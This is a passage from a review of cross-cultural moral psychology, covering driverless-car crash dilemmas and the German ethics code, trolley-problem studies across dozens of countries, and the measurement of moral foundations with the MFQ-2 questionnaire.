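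Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which rule all driverless cars should follow. The options were to save the most people, always save pedestrians, always save occupants, or choose randomly between occupants and pedestrians. Very few people in either country chose the random option. In the UK, 55.3% chose saving the most people, while in Japan 54.6% chose saving pedestrians.

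Takaguchi and colleagues consider the Japanese result consistent with the Moral Machine, in which people in Eastern countries put less weight than people in Western ones on saving the most people. Even so, the website's users worldwide preferred larger groups far more strongly than they preferred pedestrians. The British and Japanese samples were small and came from online work platforms, so the exact percentages may not hold for either population. The two studies also differed in method, since the website measured how much each attribute influenced choices between pictures, while Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to pick one rule over the others. People can favor saving the larger group in most dilemmas and still want a rule that puts pedestrians first.

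We can't tell from this evidence whether people outside the West would choose equal treatment regardless of gender, status or age. People around the world used the sliders, but the reply pools all their answers. An obvious next step would be to break the answers down by country.

### Who visited the website

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were self-selected and warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. The participants were mostly young, educated men, and they had chosen to spend time on a website about deadly crashes.

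Researchers can partly correct for this by reweighting. They calculate the result separately for each group, such as men and women, and then combine the groups in their true proportions:

reweighted AMCE = Σ W(g) × AMCE(g)

Here W(g) is group g's share of the real population and AMCE(g) is the effect of an attribute among visitors from that group. Suppose 80% of visitors are men, with an AMCE of 0.10 for sparing female characters, and 20% are women, with an AMCE of 0.20. The raw average is 0.12. If women make up half the population, the reweighted average is 0.15, and the difference of 0.03 amounts to 1.5 choices in 100. The gap between men and women in this example is larger than any gap between groups that Awad and colleagues found in their regression, so correcting for the characteristics they measured would probably change little.

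Reweighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured. Someone who found it offensive to rank lives may have closed the page after the first dilemma, and giving more weight to older women who stayed doesn't make up for that person's absence. Reweighting also doesn't help where hardly anyone took part. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries participated for a distinct African cluster to emerge.

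Bigman and Gray's first study provides a better check for the United States and Britain. Its participants were much closer to the national populations, although older Americans were somewhat underrepresented. Those given only two options answered much as the website's visitors had. In these two countries, then, the available answers affected the results more than the makeup of the sample did. Similar checks would be valuable elsewhere, especially in countries where only a small, educated minority was online in 2016.

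### Germany's ethics code

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, written by a group that included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, in line with the strongest preference among Moral Machine respondents.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist, defended this by arguing that human dignity is inviolable, so programmers may not instruct a car to hit the older person. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. According to Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, Awad and colleagues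 found no clear stance in the code on sacrificing a few people to save many.

Rule 9 matches what most people choose on gender and fitness when equality is an option, but it may conflict with German opinion on age. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* describes a driving simulation in Germany that gave participants no third option. About 90% saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person. The paper adds that egalitarians disagree about age, since some would let a car consider that a child has more life left to lose.

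Germany later passed a law that prohibits self-driving cars from weighing personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law doesn't define these characteristics. It is unclear whether crossing the road illegally counts as one, and whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. Most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to consider both.

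### Are crash dilemmas the right questions?

Hölzer objects that the dilemmas assume information that cars don't have. Current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or status, and they sometimes miscount people. Cars also have to act on probabilities, whereas participants in a dilemma know exactly who will die. Hölzer concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default rather than swerve.

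This objection is strongest against rules that favor the young or the rich. Bigman and Gray's alternative, treating everyone equally, is easier to build because a car can be designed not to detect personal features. But ignoring age doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer explains that smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect, so a car may put children at greater risk even if its designers didn't intend it.

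Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair mention a possible defense of unrealistic cases. If people respond differently to two scenarios that differ in one respect, the contrast can be informative even though neither would ever happen. This defense works better for psychologists, who want to know whether age matters to people, than for engineers, who need to know what to do when a sensor is 60% sure it has detected a person. Some researchers study ordinary driving instead. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes a 2025 study based on low-stakes traffic situations.

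Another complaint is that the dilemmas draw attention away from who is responsible for a crash. In *MIT’s Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) argues that the website helped move public debate away from shared responsibility, including in partly automated cars, and that its makers could have foreseen this from the design of the questions. The website's effect on the debate is hard to measure, but there is evidence that buyers care about responsibility for crashes.

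In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose among self-driving cars that differed in five ways. Whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians had no significant effect on their choices. People preferred cars that had a lower chance of accidents and cars for which manufacturers or software developers, not drivers, would be responsible.

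By contrast, Takaguchi and colleagues estimated that a switch from saving the most people to saving pedestrians was worth about £4,180 to Japanese participants, but was like a £10,700 price increase to British participants. The options differed only in price and moral rule, and earlier questions had focused on that rule, which may have made it seem more important. The Korean average may also hide opposing views, since men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect drivers.

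Driverless taxis now carry passengers, so who is responsible when one injures someone is no longer a hypothetical question. *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared how people judged occupants of private driverless cars, driverless taxis and ordinary taxis that had injured a pedestrian in the same way. None of the occupants had any control over the vehicle. Participants in both China and South Korea still held the occupants of driverless vehicles more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers, because they thought those occupants should have foreseen what might happen.

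## Trolley dilemmas in more than forty countries

The Moral Machine's crash scenarios derive from older stories about a runaway trolley. Philosophers devised these stories to work out when someone may kill one person to save several, and psychologists call any scenario with this structure a sacrificial dilemma. In the trolley stories, a human bystander makes the decision, not a machine. But researchers have presented them in more countries than almost any other moral dilemma, and they separate two features that the crash scenarios combine.

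### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

In all three standard cases, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In Switch, the bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Loop is the same except that the side track curves back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. In Footbridge, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

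One difference between the cases is whether the harm is a means to the goal. In Switch, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. In Footbridge, the plan works only if the man's body stops the trolley. The doctrine of double effect, which also influences the law of war, permits some harms as side effects but not as means. It may allow an army to bomb a weapons factory even though civilians nearby will die, but not to bomb civilians to make the enemy surrender.

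The other feature is personal force, meaning that the bystander uses their own muscles to harm the victim. Footbridge involves personal force, while Switch and Loop don't. Loop is harder to classify on the first feature because people disagree about whether the bystander intends the death or merely foresees it.

Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgment, because it favors the best overall outcome, and rejecting it a deontological one, because it follows rules, rights or duties. These labels describe only the answer, so someone can give a "utilitarian" answer without holding any utilitarian principle.

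### The same order in 42 countries

In June 2017, the Moral Machine's makers added a "Classic" section with these three cases to the website. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 visitors who completed all three. It included only countries with at least 200 such visitors.

| Case | Body stops the trolley | Personal force | Average share choosing sacrifice |
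|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

In all 42 countries, visitors accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The largest earlier dataset on all three cases covered 19 countries. In two of these, both with very small samples, people accepted the sacrifice slightly more often in Loop than in Switch, but the new data suggest that this was due to chance.

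Awad and colleagues plotted both gaps against each country's sample size. If countries differ only by chance, their results should converge as samples grow. The gap between Switch and Loop did converge, so it may be about the same everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones, which points to real cultural differences in how people judge the push.

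Countries also differed widely in how often people accepted any sacrifice. Earlier studies compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that people in the East accept sacrifice less than people in the West. The new data show the same difference but suggest it is less general. Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia, so the earlier studies compared countries near opposite ends of the range. Asian countries, which ranged from Vietnam (most willing) to China (least willing), varied more than Western ones.

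The order is more reliable than the absolute percentages. As in the crash scenarios, men, young people and the college-educated were heavily overrepresented. Acceptance of the push has also risen over recent decades, and is about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. In a sample of older people, acceptance would probably be below 51%.

### Does the ease of leaving friends explain the levels?

Awad and colleagues proposed that acceptance of sacrifice depends on relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Thomson, Yuki and colleagues had measured it in *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (2018). Where it is low, people keep the same friends for life and can't easily replace them, so they have more reason to avoid offending people.

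In Western experiments, people trusted someone less, and were less keen to have them as a partner, if that person endorsed sacrifice in a trolley problem. Endorsing it should therefore damage a person's social standing more in a society with low relational mobility. The opposite prediction was also reasonable, because people who can pick their partners freely have to compete to be picked, which could make an opinion that sounds untrustworthy more damaging.

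Among the 23 of 42 countries with relational mobility scores, people accepted sacrifice more often where mobility was higher, which supported the original prediction.

| Case | Correlation, 23 countries | Correlation, Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Loop | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Footbridge | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The correlations across all 23 countries held after controls for individualism, national income and religiosity. The correlations within Asia are very strong, but the published statistics imply that they are based on only six countries, and the 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98. Those six countries also account for most of the overall correlation, because the countries outside Asia cluster at the high end of both measures.

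Galton's problem arises here because China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan are neighbors with a long shared history. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalyzed the data with a model that accounts for shared ancestry and geographic proximity. Relational mobility no longer predicted answers to Switch or Loop, but it predicted answers to Footbridge more strongly than before.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Claessens et al* (2020) that this might be right. Every experiment they knew of that had found a loss of trust used Footbridge, a similar case such as smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers, or a set of cases that included one of these. Two studies that used only Switch had found no loss of trust, though all their participants were North American. Perhaps only the push in Footbridge makes a person look untrustworthy, and relational mobility should then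 matter only in that case. Something else would have to explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop, and Awad and colleagues don't know what.

The reanalysis also added countries with fewer than 200 participants, so the controls may not be the only reason for the change. Models of this kind did well in Claessens and colleagues' later simulations, but *Non-Independence of Nations* warns against using the same remedy for every dataset.

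Other research gives the explanation mixed support. *Low Relational Mobility Fosters Interpersonal Indecision Through Increased Sensitivity to Social Rejection* (2025), based on 2,874 people in three countries, links low mobility to greater sensitivity to rejection, as the explanation requires. But *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (Claessens and Kyritsis, 2022) found no relationship between relational mobility and how people judge taking a bribe, cheating on taxes, dodging a fare or claiming benefits they aren't entitled to. A person who excuses bribery presumably looks untrustworthy too, so if fear of losing friends shapes moral opinions in general, the effect should have appeared there. The link with Footbridge is worth taking seriously, but only as a finding about that one dilemma.

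### A replication in 45 countries

Footbridge differs from Switch in both features, so the website's data can't show how much each one matters. In 2009, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues separated the two in experiments on Americans and concluded that people object to harm as a means mainly when it also takes personal force. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). They set their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

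Each participant read one version of the trolley story and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers compared two versions to isolate personal force, one in which the bystander uses a pole to push the man off the bridge and one in which the bystander flips a switch that drops him onto the track. They compared the second version with the ordinary Switch case to isolate harm as a means.

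The researchers divided the countries into the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters from the Moral Machine. The table shows how many points each feature took off the average rating.

| Feature | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Harm as a means | 0.99 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Extra drop when both are present | None detected | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Bago and colleagues judged these results by Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They required a factor above 10 to conclude that there was an effect and below 1/10 to conclude that there was none. The factors for personal force and for harm as a means were both above 10 in all three clusters.

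The extra drop, the distinctive claim of the American research, easily met the threshold for evidence in the West. It narrowly missed the threshold in the South, with a factor of 9.4, and the result in the East was inconclusive, with a factor of 0.6. This is not evidence that Eastern participants lack the reaction. The researchers had planned on 1,800 people per cluster for this test, but after exclusions they had 2,971 in the West, 690 in the South and 323 in the East.

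Those exclusions removed 81% of the sample, mostly because people already knew this kind of dilemma. The extra drop became clear in the South when the researchers put those people back, and in the East as well when they included everyone. The initially unclear results in those two regions therefore look more like a shortage of data than a difference between cultures. However, participants also read a parallel story about a speedboat and drowning swimmers, and there the extra drop was clear only in the West, regardless of who was included. The speedboat story was written for Americans, and more people in the East and South said the material was confusing.

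Bago and colleagues had also expected both features to matter more in collectivistic countries, because they thought people there feel guilt and shame more intensely. The planned tests were inconclusive for both countries and individuals. When all participants were included, two of the tests gave moderate evidence for the prediction, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and advise caution. Individualism was associated with several preferences in the Moral Machine, but it explains little here.

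Borrowing the Moral Machine's clusters is also a problem because they rest on one set of moral judgments rather than an independent measure of culture. Acceptance of sacrifice varies so much within Asia that an Eastern average could hide countries that react quite differently, and a few hundred people spread over the cluster are too few to reveal those differences. An effect that appears in all three clusters is therefore good evidence of a shared direction across broad regions, but weaker evidence about each country in them.

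Personal force may also affect judgments more than actions. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and shocking a third person instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted what they did, but it made no difference whether they would have to deliver the shock up close or from a distance.

### Trust in leaders who accept sacrifice

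The relational mobility theory depends on the assumption that people outside the West also trust those who endorse sacrifice less. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested a similar assumption in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, using dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic with 23,929 participants in 22 countries in late 2020.

Some dilemmas were about harming a few to benefit many, such as giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Others were about impartial helping, such as sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good instead of reserving it for the leader's own country. Utilitarians typically favor both kinds of policy, but people who accept one don't necessarily accept the other. In Bago and colleagues' data, acceptance of the trolley sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with general support for harming some to help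 more, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with support for impartial helping.

Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their trust in a leader who had taken one side of a dilemma. Leaders who endorsed sacrifice averaged 3.35, and those who rejected it averaged 4.95. The pattern reversed for impartial helping, where leaders who endorsed it averaged 4.51 and those who put their own citizens first averaged 3.98. Participants also voted on who should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Only 28% voted for the person who endorsed sacrifice, while 60% voted for the one who endorsed impartial helping. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds and their own views on the policies, support for the person who endorsed impartial helping fell to an even split, but most people still voted against the one who endorsed sacrifice.

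Everett and colleagues found the predicted pattern in all 22 countries. Their figure for each country measures the contrast between the two kinds of dilemma, so it doesn't show whether endorsing sacrifice by itself lowered trust there. In the trust ratings, the contrast was smallest in Israel, South Korea and China. The South Korean and Chinese results fit slightly poorly with the relational mobility theory, which depends on endorsing sacrifice carrying a high social penalty in East Asia. But distrusting a politician is different from ending a friendship, and the study didn't test the theory directly.

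In the ventilator result, people trusted a leader less for saying that younger patients should come first, even though Moral Machine participants preferred to spare the young. The findings are only loosely comparable, because one concerns trust in a leader during a ventilator shortage and the other concerns choices between crash victims. Still, a company that programs a popular preference into its product could lose trust by announcing it.

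### Everyday wrongs in Iran and the United States

Few people will ever have to decide whether to push a man off a bridge. Such a strange case might exaggerate differences between societies, because people have no shared practice to guide them, or it might hide differences that appear in judgments about money, family and sex.

*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) used 150 short stories from an earlier American study. The stories covered topics such as lying, infidelity and lending money to a struggling friend. Participants in Tehran rated each story on several scales, including how much harm it involved, how far it broke social norms and how emotional it was. The researchers then looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together.

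The researchers found the same three groups of ratings in the Iranian data as in the American data, and labeled them norm violation, intention and social affect (roughly, emotional response). Only "socialness", a rating of how much a story involved social interaction, didn't fit. It clearly belonged with social affect in the American study but not in the Iranian one, and the researchers suspect that the Persian translation was unclear.

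This is a weak check on the trolley studies. It had only 25 Iranian participants, all university-educated employees of two hospitals. A panel of psychiatrists had also removed four stories as incompatible with Iranian culture, and those were the most likely to have divided the two countries. More importantly, Yazdanpanah and colleagues compared how the ratings fit together, not how high they were. Iranians and Americans could both treat infidelity as a breach of norms while one group condemned it far more harshly. The study gives some reason to think that people in both countries organize everyday wrongs in similar ways, but it can't show whether extreme dilemmas exaggerate or hide differences in the severity of people's judgments.

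### What a designer can take from a shared order

Suppose 90%, 82% and 62% of people in one country accept the sacrifice in Switch, Loop and Footbridge, compared with 70%, 58% and 36% in another. The order is the same in both countries, but only in the first would most people push the man. Something like this must happen in the real data, since the average for Footbridge is 51% and countries differ widely around it. Whether a rule permitted or prohibited the push, it would go against the majority in some countries.

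A designer can use the order to predict which version of a harmful action people are more likely to accept. A car that swerves away from five pedestrians and hits one resembles Switch. A car that rams a cyclist so that the wreck blocks a runaway truck resembles Loop, and should meet more resistance everywhere if people hold machines to the same standards as bystanders. But the average difference is only nine percentage points, and 72% of visitors accepted the sacrifice even in Loop.

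The larger gap, between Loop and Footbridge, is harder to apply to machines because it depends partly on personal force. That means force from a person's own muscles, which a program that steers a car or allocates ventilators does not use. In all three cases, the choice is also between five certain deaths and one, so a designer cannot use them to decide whether a machine may kill one person to save two, or to spare five people a 30% risk of death.

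## Moral foundations questionnaires across nations

Crash and trolley dilemmas are about who should live and who should die, but people also condemn many acts unrelated to life and death, such as betraying a friend, insulting a parent, or having sex in ways that hurt nobody. Moral foundations theory tries to cover this wider range, and researchers have used its questionnaire in hundreds of studies.

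### From Indian mourning rules to five foundations

Moral foundations theory owes much to Richard Shweder's research in India. In 1987, his team reported that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke purity rules about death (recounted in Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*). Most Westerners would see nothing wrong, because nobody is harmed or cheated. Shweder's theory of three ethics treats the Brahmins' view as a moral judgment rather than local etiquette.

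In 2004, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph combined such findings with evolutionary psychology to propose five moral foundations, or types of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. UK WVS's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, an essay by Atari and Haidt, sets out the theory's four claims: the human mind has a "first draft" of morality before experience; culture edits the draft as a child grows up; moral judgments start as intuitions, and reasoning mostly comes later; and there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring problems in social life.

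The original questionnaire, from 2011, has 30 items. In half of them, people rate how relevant something is when they decide what is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

Researchers often call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and purity "binding", because they hold groups together. American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three.

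### Trouble with the original questionnaire

An early comparison found that people in Asia cared slightly more about loyalty and purity than Westerners did. But all the participants had found the same American website and answered in English.

Later researchers tested whether the questionnaire measures the same five things everywhere. They used a five-factor model, which treats the answers as products of five underlying attitudes. One team gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries, which it divided into three sets of nine. In all nine countries of the first set, the model produced an impossible correlation (above 1) between at least two foundations, a sign that the data can't separate five attitudes. The team then regrouped the items based on the first set's answers. The regrouped model ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine.

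The team pointed out that the short version has only four items per foundation and that all students saw the items in the same order, which can make answers to neighboring items more alike. But two other questionnaires had worked better with the same students, so the sample was probably not the main problem.

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports a more favorable result from a short version of the questionnaire used in 30 societies: the five-factor structure was stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping societies this way, since a large group can hide a country where the model fails. But even in this analysis the loadings differed between the two groups, so the questionnaire passed only the first level of measurement invariance, and comparing national averages requires the third. Neither study justifies ranking countries,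 whichever is right about the structure.

Some items also worked poorly. Translators struggled to express in Persian the idea that an act is wrong because it is "unnatural". One purity item was about whether God would approve of an action, so it partly measured belief in God. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found that no existing model adequately fit the answers from samples totaling 11,496 people. The paper's own model kept care and fairness but divided the three binding foundations into five, with loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country.

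### Splitting fairness in two

Suppose two friends earn $1,000 from a job on which one of them did most of the work. Some people would call an even split fair, while others would say the harder worker deserves more. The original questionnaire combined both ideas in a single fairness score. Atari and colleagues replaced it with two foundations, equality and proportionality, in a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2. A person can endorse both, wanting hard work rewarded and also a smaller gap between rich and poor.

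The team began with 116 statements and tested them in India and the United States. In further rounds, they added Iran, then Ecuador and China, and reduced the list to 50. After a final round in 19 new populations, 36 statements remained, six for each foundation. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One care item is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", and one proportionality item is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money."

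Atari and colleagues tried to avoid statements that nearly everyone would give the top answer, because such statements reveal little about how people differ. They later dropped a statement that everyone should have equal opportunities in life, on which Americans averaged 4.30 and Indians 4.26 in the first round. They kept a statement that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, on which the averages were 2.43 and 3.40. This approach is sensible if the aim is to measure differences, but the questionnaire will tend to miss things that people everywhere agree on.

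It also narrowed the meaning of equality. The formal definition includes equal treatment, but all six final equality statements are about dividing money, rewards or other resources. A country's low equality score is therefore not evidence that its people would want a self-driving car to favor women over men.

### Which scores passed the test

The 19-population study had 3,902 participants, about 205 in each country. They came from online panels, and the researchers set quotas so that each sample would resemble its country in age, gender and political views.

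To test the first level of invariance, Atari and colleagues fitted a six-factor model to all 19 populations. The model scored 0.896 on one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and many researchers want at least 0.95. It met the usual standards on two other indices, and the team considered the overall fit good.

For the other two levels, the team used a method called alignment, because loadings and intercepts are almost never exactly equal across 19 countries. Alignment looks for a solution in which most are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. By a common rule of thumb, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% differ.

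| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

Five foundations passed, and purity failed on its intercepts. Loyalty barely passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in each of 19 populations) differed, and one more would have put it over the limit. Care also passed, but the practical difference between it and loyalty is larger than their shared result suggests.

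Another weakness of the purity scale is that three of its six items had low loadings: treating the body as a temple, preferring natural medicines and disliking foul language. The items with high loadings were about chastity, virginity before marriage and unusual sexual fetishes. The purity score therefore mostly measures attitudes toward sex and is a poor guide to the mourning rules that inspired the foundation.

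### High and low scores

The table shows the highest and lowest national averages on the five-point scale and how strongly each foundation correlates with a population's cultural distance from the United States.

| Foundation | Highest | Lowest | Lowest except Japan | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Egypt, 4.38 | Japan, 3.03 | Peru, 3.62 | 0.16 |
| Equality | Egypt, 3.56 | Japan, 2.27 | New Zealand, 2.61 | 0.16 |
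| Proportionality | Egypt, 4.37 | Japan, 3.14 | New Zealand, 3.61 | 0.18 |
| Loyalty | Egypt, 4.42 | Japan, 2.66 | New Zealand, 3.22 | 0.25 |
| Authority | Nigeria, 4.21 | Japan, 2.67 | New Zealand, 3.48 | 0.15 |
| Purity | Egypt, 4.19 | Ireland, 2.51 | Ireland, 2.51 | 0.43 |

Japanese respondents may be reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well, and Egyptians may be unusually willing to. This seems a more plausible explanation for the low Japanese scores than that the Japanese care less than anyone else about all four of suffering, merit, loyalty and authority. The invariance test can't detect such response habits.

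The same problem affects the last column. All six correlations are positive, so people in societies less like the United States tended to score higher on every foundation, although the correlation for equality was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only 14 of the 19 populations had a distance score, and Egypt, which had very high averages, was by far the most distant. Atari and colleagues conclude that purity and loyalty are the least WEIRD foundations. The evidence for purity is fairly strong, because a general habit of giving high answers would not explain why its correlation is much larger than the others. The evidence for loyalty is weaker, because its correlation stands out much less.

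Galton's problem also remains. The researchers adjusted their error estimates for geographic closeness but say they had too few countries for a formal test of independence.

Egypt's average score exceeds Ireland's by about 0.5 standard deviations on care, 1.4 on loyalty and 2.1 on purity. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Egyptian would score higher than a randomly chosen Irish person 65% of the time on care, 84% on loyalty and 93% on purity. A general tendency to give high answers could account for the gap in care, but it would have to be very strong to produce the gap in purity.

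Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by comparing foundations within each country. In all 19 populations, either equality or purity had the lowest average, and proportionality scored higher than equality. The equality statements are more extreme than the proportionality statements, however, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people everywhere prefer reward for effort to equal shares. Many people who reject identical incomes would accept much less inequality than their country has now.

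The scale makes shared directions hard to detect because it has no negative half. Someone who opposes equal incomes and someone who has never thought about them might both choose 1. An average of 2.6 therefore shows weak support, but it doesn't show that most people are opposed.

### Religion, politics and gender

Religious groups differed most on purity, where Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Group membership accounted for 46% of the variation in purity scores, compared with 24% for loyalty and 8% for care. Atari and colleagues conclude that moral differences between religions exceed those between nations. However, more than 80% of the Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which makes the effect of being Muslim hard to separate from that of living in an Arab country.

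Within groups, more religious people scored much higher on purity, and somewhat higher on equality, loyalty and authority, when the other foundations were held constant. They scored lower on proportionality and slightly lower on care.

Equality and authority had the strongest links to where participants placed themselves on a ten-point political scale from left to right. With the other foundations held constant, one extra point on equality was associated with a position 0.57 points further left, and one extra point on authority with a position 0.55 points further right. Care was also associated with the left, and proportionality, loyalty and purity with the right.

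These models let average scores differ between countries but estimated a single link for all of them, so they can't show whether, for instance, authority goes with right-wing politics in Russia as it does in France. The best evidence that such links vary between countries comes from separate samples. In a mostly American sample, purity correlated with religiosity at 0.72. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, found a correlation of only 0.19 among trainee teachers in Ghana. The two studies measured religiosity differently, and most of the Ghanaians called themselves very religious, which leaves less room for a correlation. Even so, applying the American figure to the Ghanaian sample would have greatly overestimated the correlation.

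Differences between men and women were small by comparison. Across the 19 populations, women scored 0.16 points higher on equality and 0.09 higher on purity, while men scored up to 0.09 higher on proportionality, loyalty and authority. Men and women did not clearly differ on care.

Atari and colleagues also calculated the gap between the average man and woman on all six foundations together, and found it was smallest in France and largest in Mexico. The raw gaps were close, at 0.46 and 0.56 standard deviations, but correcting for measurement error and sample size changed them to 0.36 and 2.13. Because the correction changes the gaps so much, the ranking of countries by gender difference is not very informative.

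### Two groups of foundations or one

In American data, the foundations form two groups, one of care and equality and the other of loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality. This looks like the familiar division between individualizing and binding concerns, and many researchers combine scores accordingly.

Atari and colleagues looked for groups of moral foundations in each of the 19 populations. In 16 of them, the foundations formed a single group. In the other three, the foundations divided: the division in Ireland and New Zealand resembled the American one, but in Peru equality grouped with purity.

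The correlation between equality and proportionality also varied. It was 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and about zero in Belgium, with an average of 0.21. People in the Emirates who favor equal incomes also tend to want hard work rewarded, while in Belgium the two views are almost unrelated.

Atari and colleagues read this as evidence that cultures organize moral concerns differently. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 populations, but loyalty did in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, proportionality in Morocco and equality in Belgium. That may be right, but a habit of giving high answers would also merge two groups into one, since it makes every score rise and fall together. About 200 people per country is also a small sample for mapping such links. The safer conclusion is that researchers shouldn't assume the American division exists elsewhere.

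### Newer samples

Wild and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in Ghana. Their 1,049 participants, all at one university, took the MFQ-2 in English. The six-factor model fit well, scoring 0.980 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. But a model with a single general factor also met that standard, at 0.956, so a good fit on this index is weak evidence for six separate foundations.

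When the researchers modeled individualizing and binding concerns as two broader attitudes, the two correlated at 0.97, which made them almost impossible to tell apart. Equality, unlike the other foundations, was only weakly linked to the broader attitude it was supposed to share with care. The purity items were also not very consistent with one another. Their reliability was 0.58, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

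Wild and colleagues report that a 2024 validation in Turkey supported the six-factor structure. The six factors have now appeared in several non-Western samples. Purity remains the weakest scale, and the broader division of the foundations into two groups remains the least well-supported part of the theory.

The largest set of MFQ-2 scores covers 90,802 people in 48 nations. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) collected the scores for *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* as a benchmark for language models, which misjudged many countries. The average is almost 1,900 people per country, nine times as many as in the 19-population study. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They surveyed another 4,666 people in local languages in nine non-English-speaking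 countries.

In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) included proportionality among the binding foundations and found that the oldest participants in American and British samples scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher on these foundations than the youngest. Without weighting by age, a country could therefore look more traditional just because its sample was older.

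Participants in the 48 nations answered online, so even after weighting they may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. The samples of 1,900 people per country make the average answers very precise, but that precision doesn't help if a question means different things in different places.

### Are the foundations distinct, and are they innate?

Some critics think there are too many foundations. Kurt Gray, Bigman's coauthor on the self-driving car studies, argues that all moral judgments are about harm. Others propose fairness or justice as the single basis of morality. Atari and colleagues reply that these critics offer little reason for a single basis except simplicity, and that different concerns predict different attitudes.

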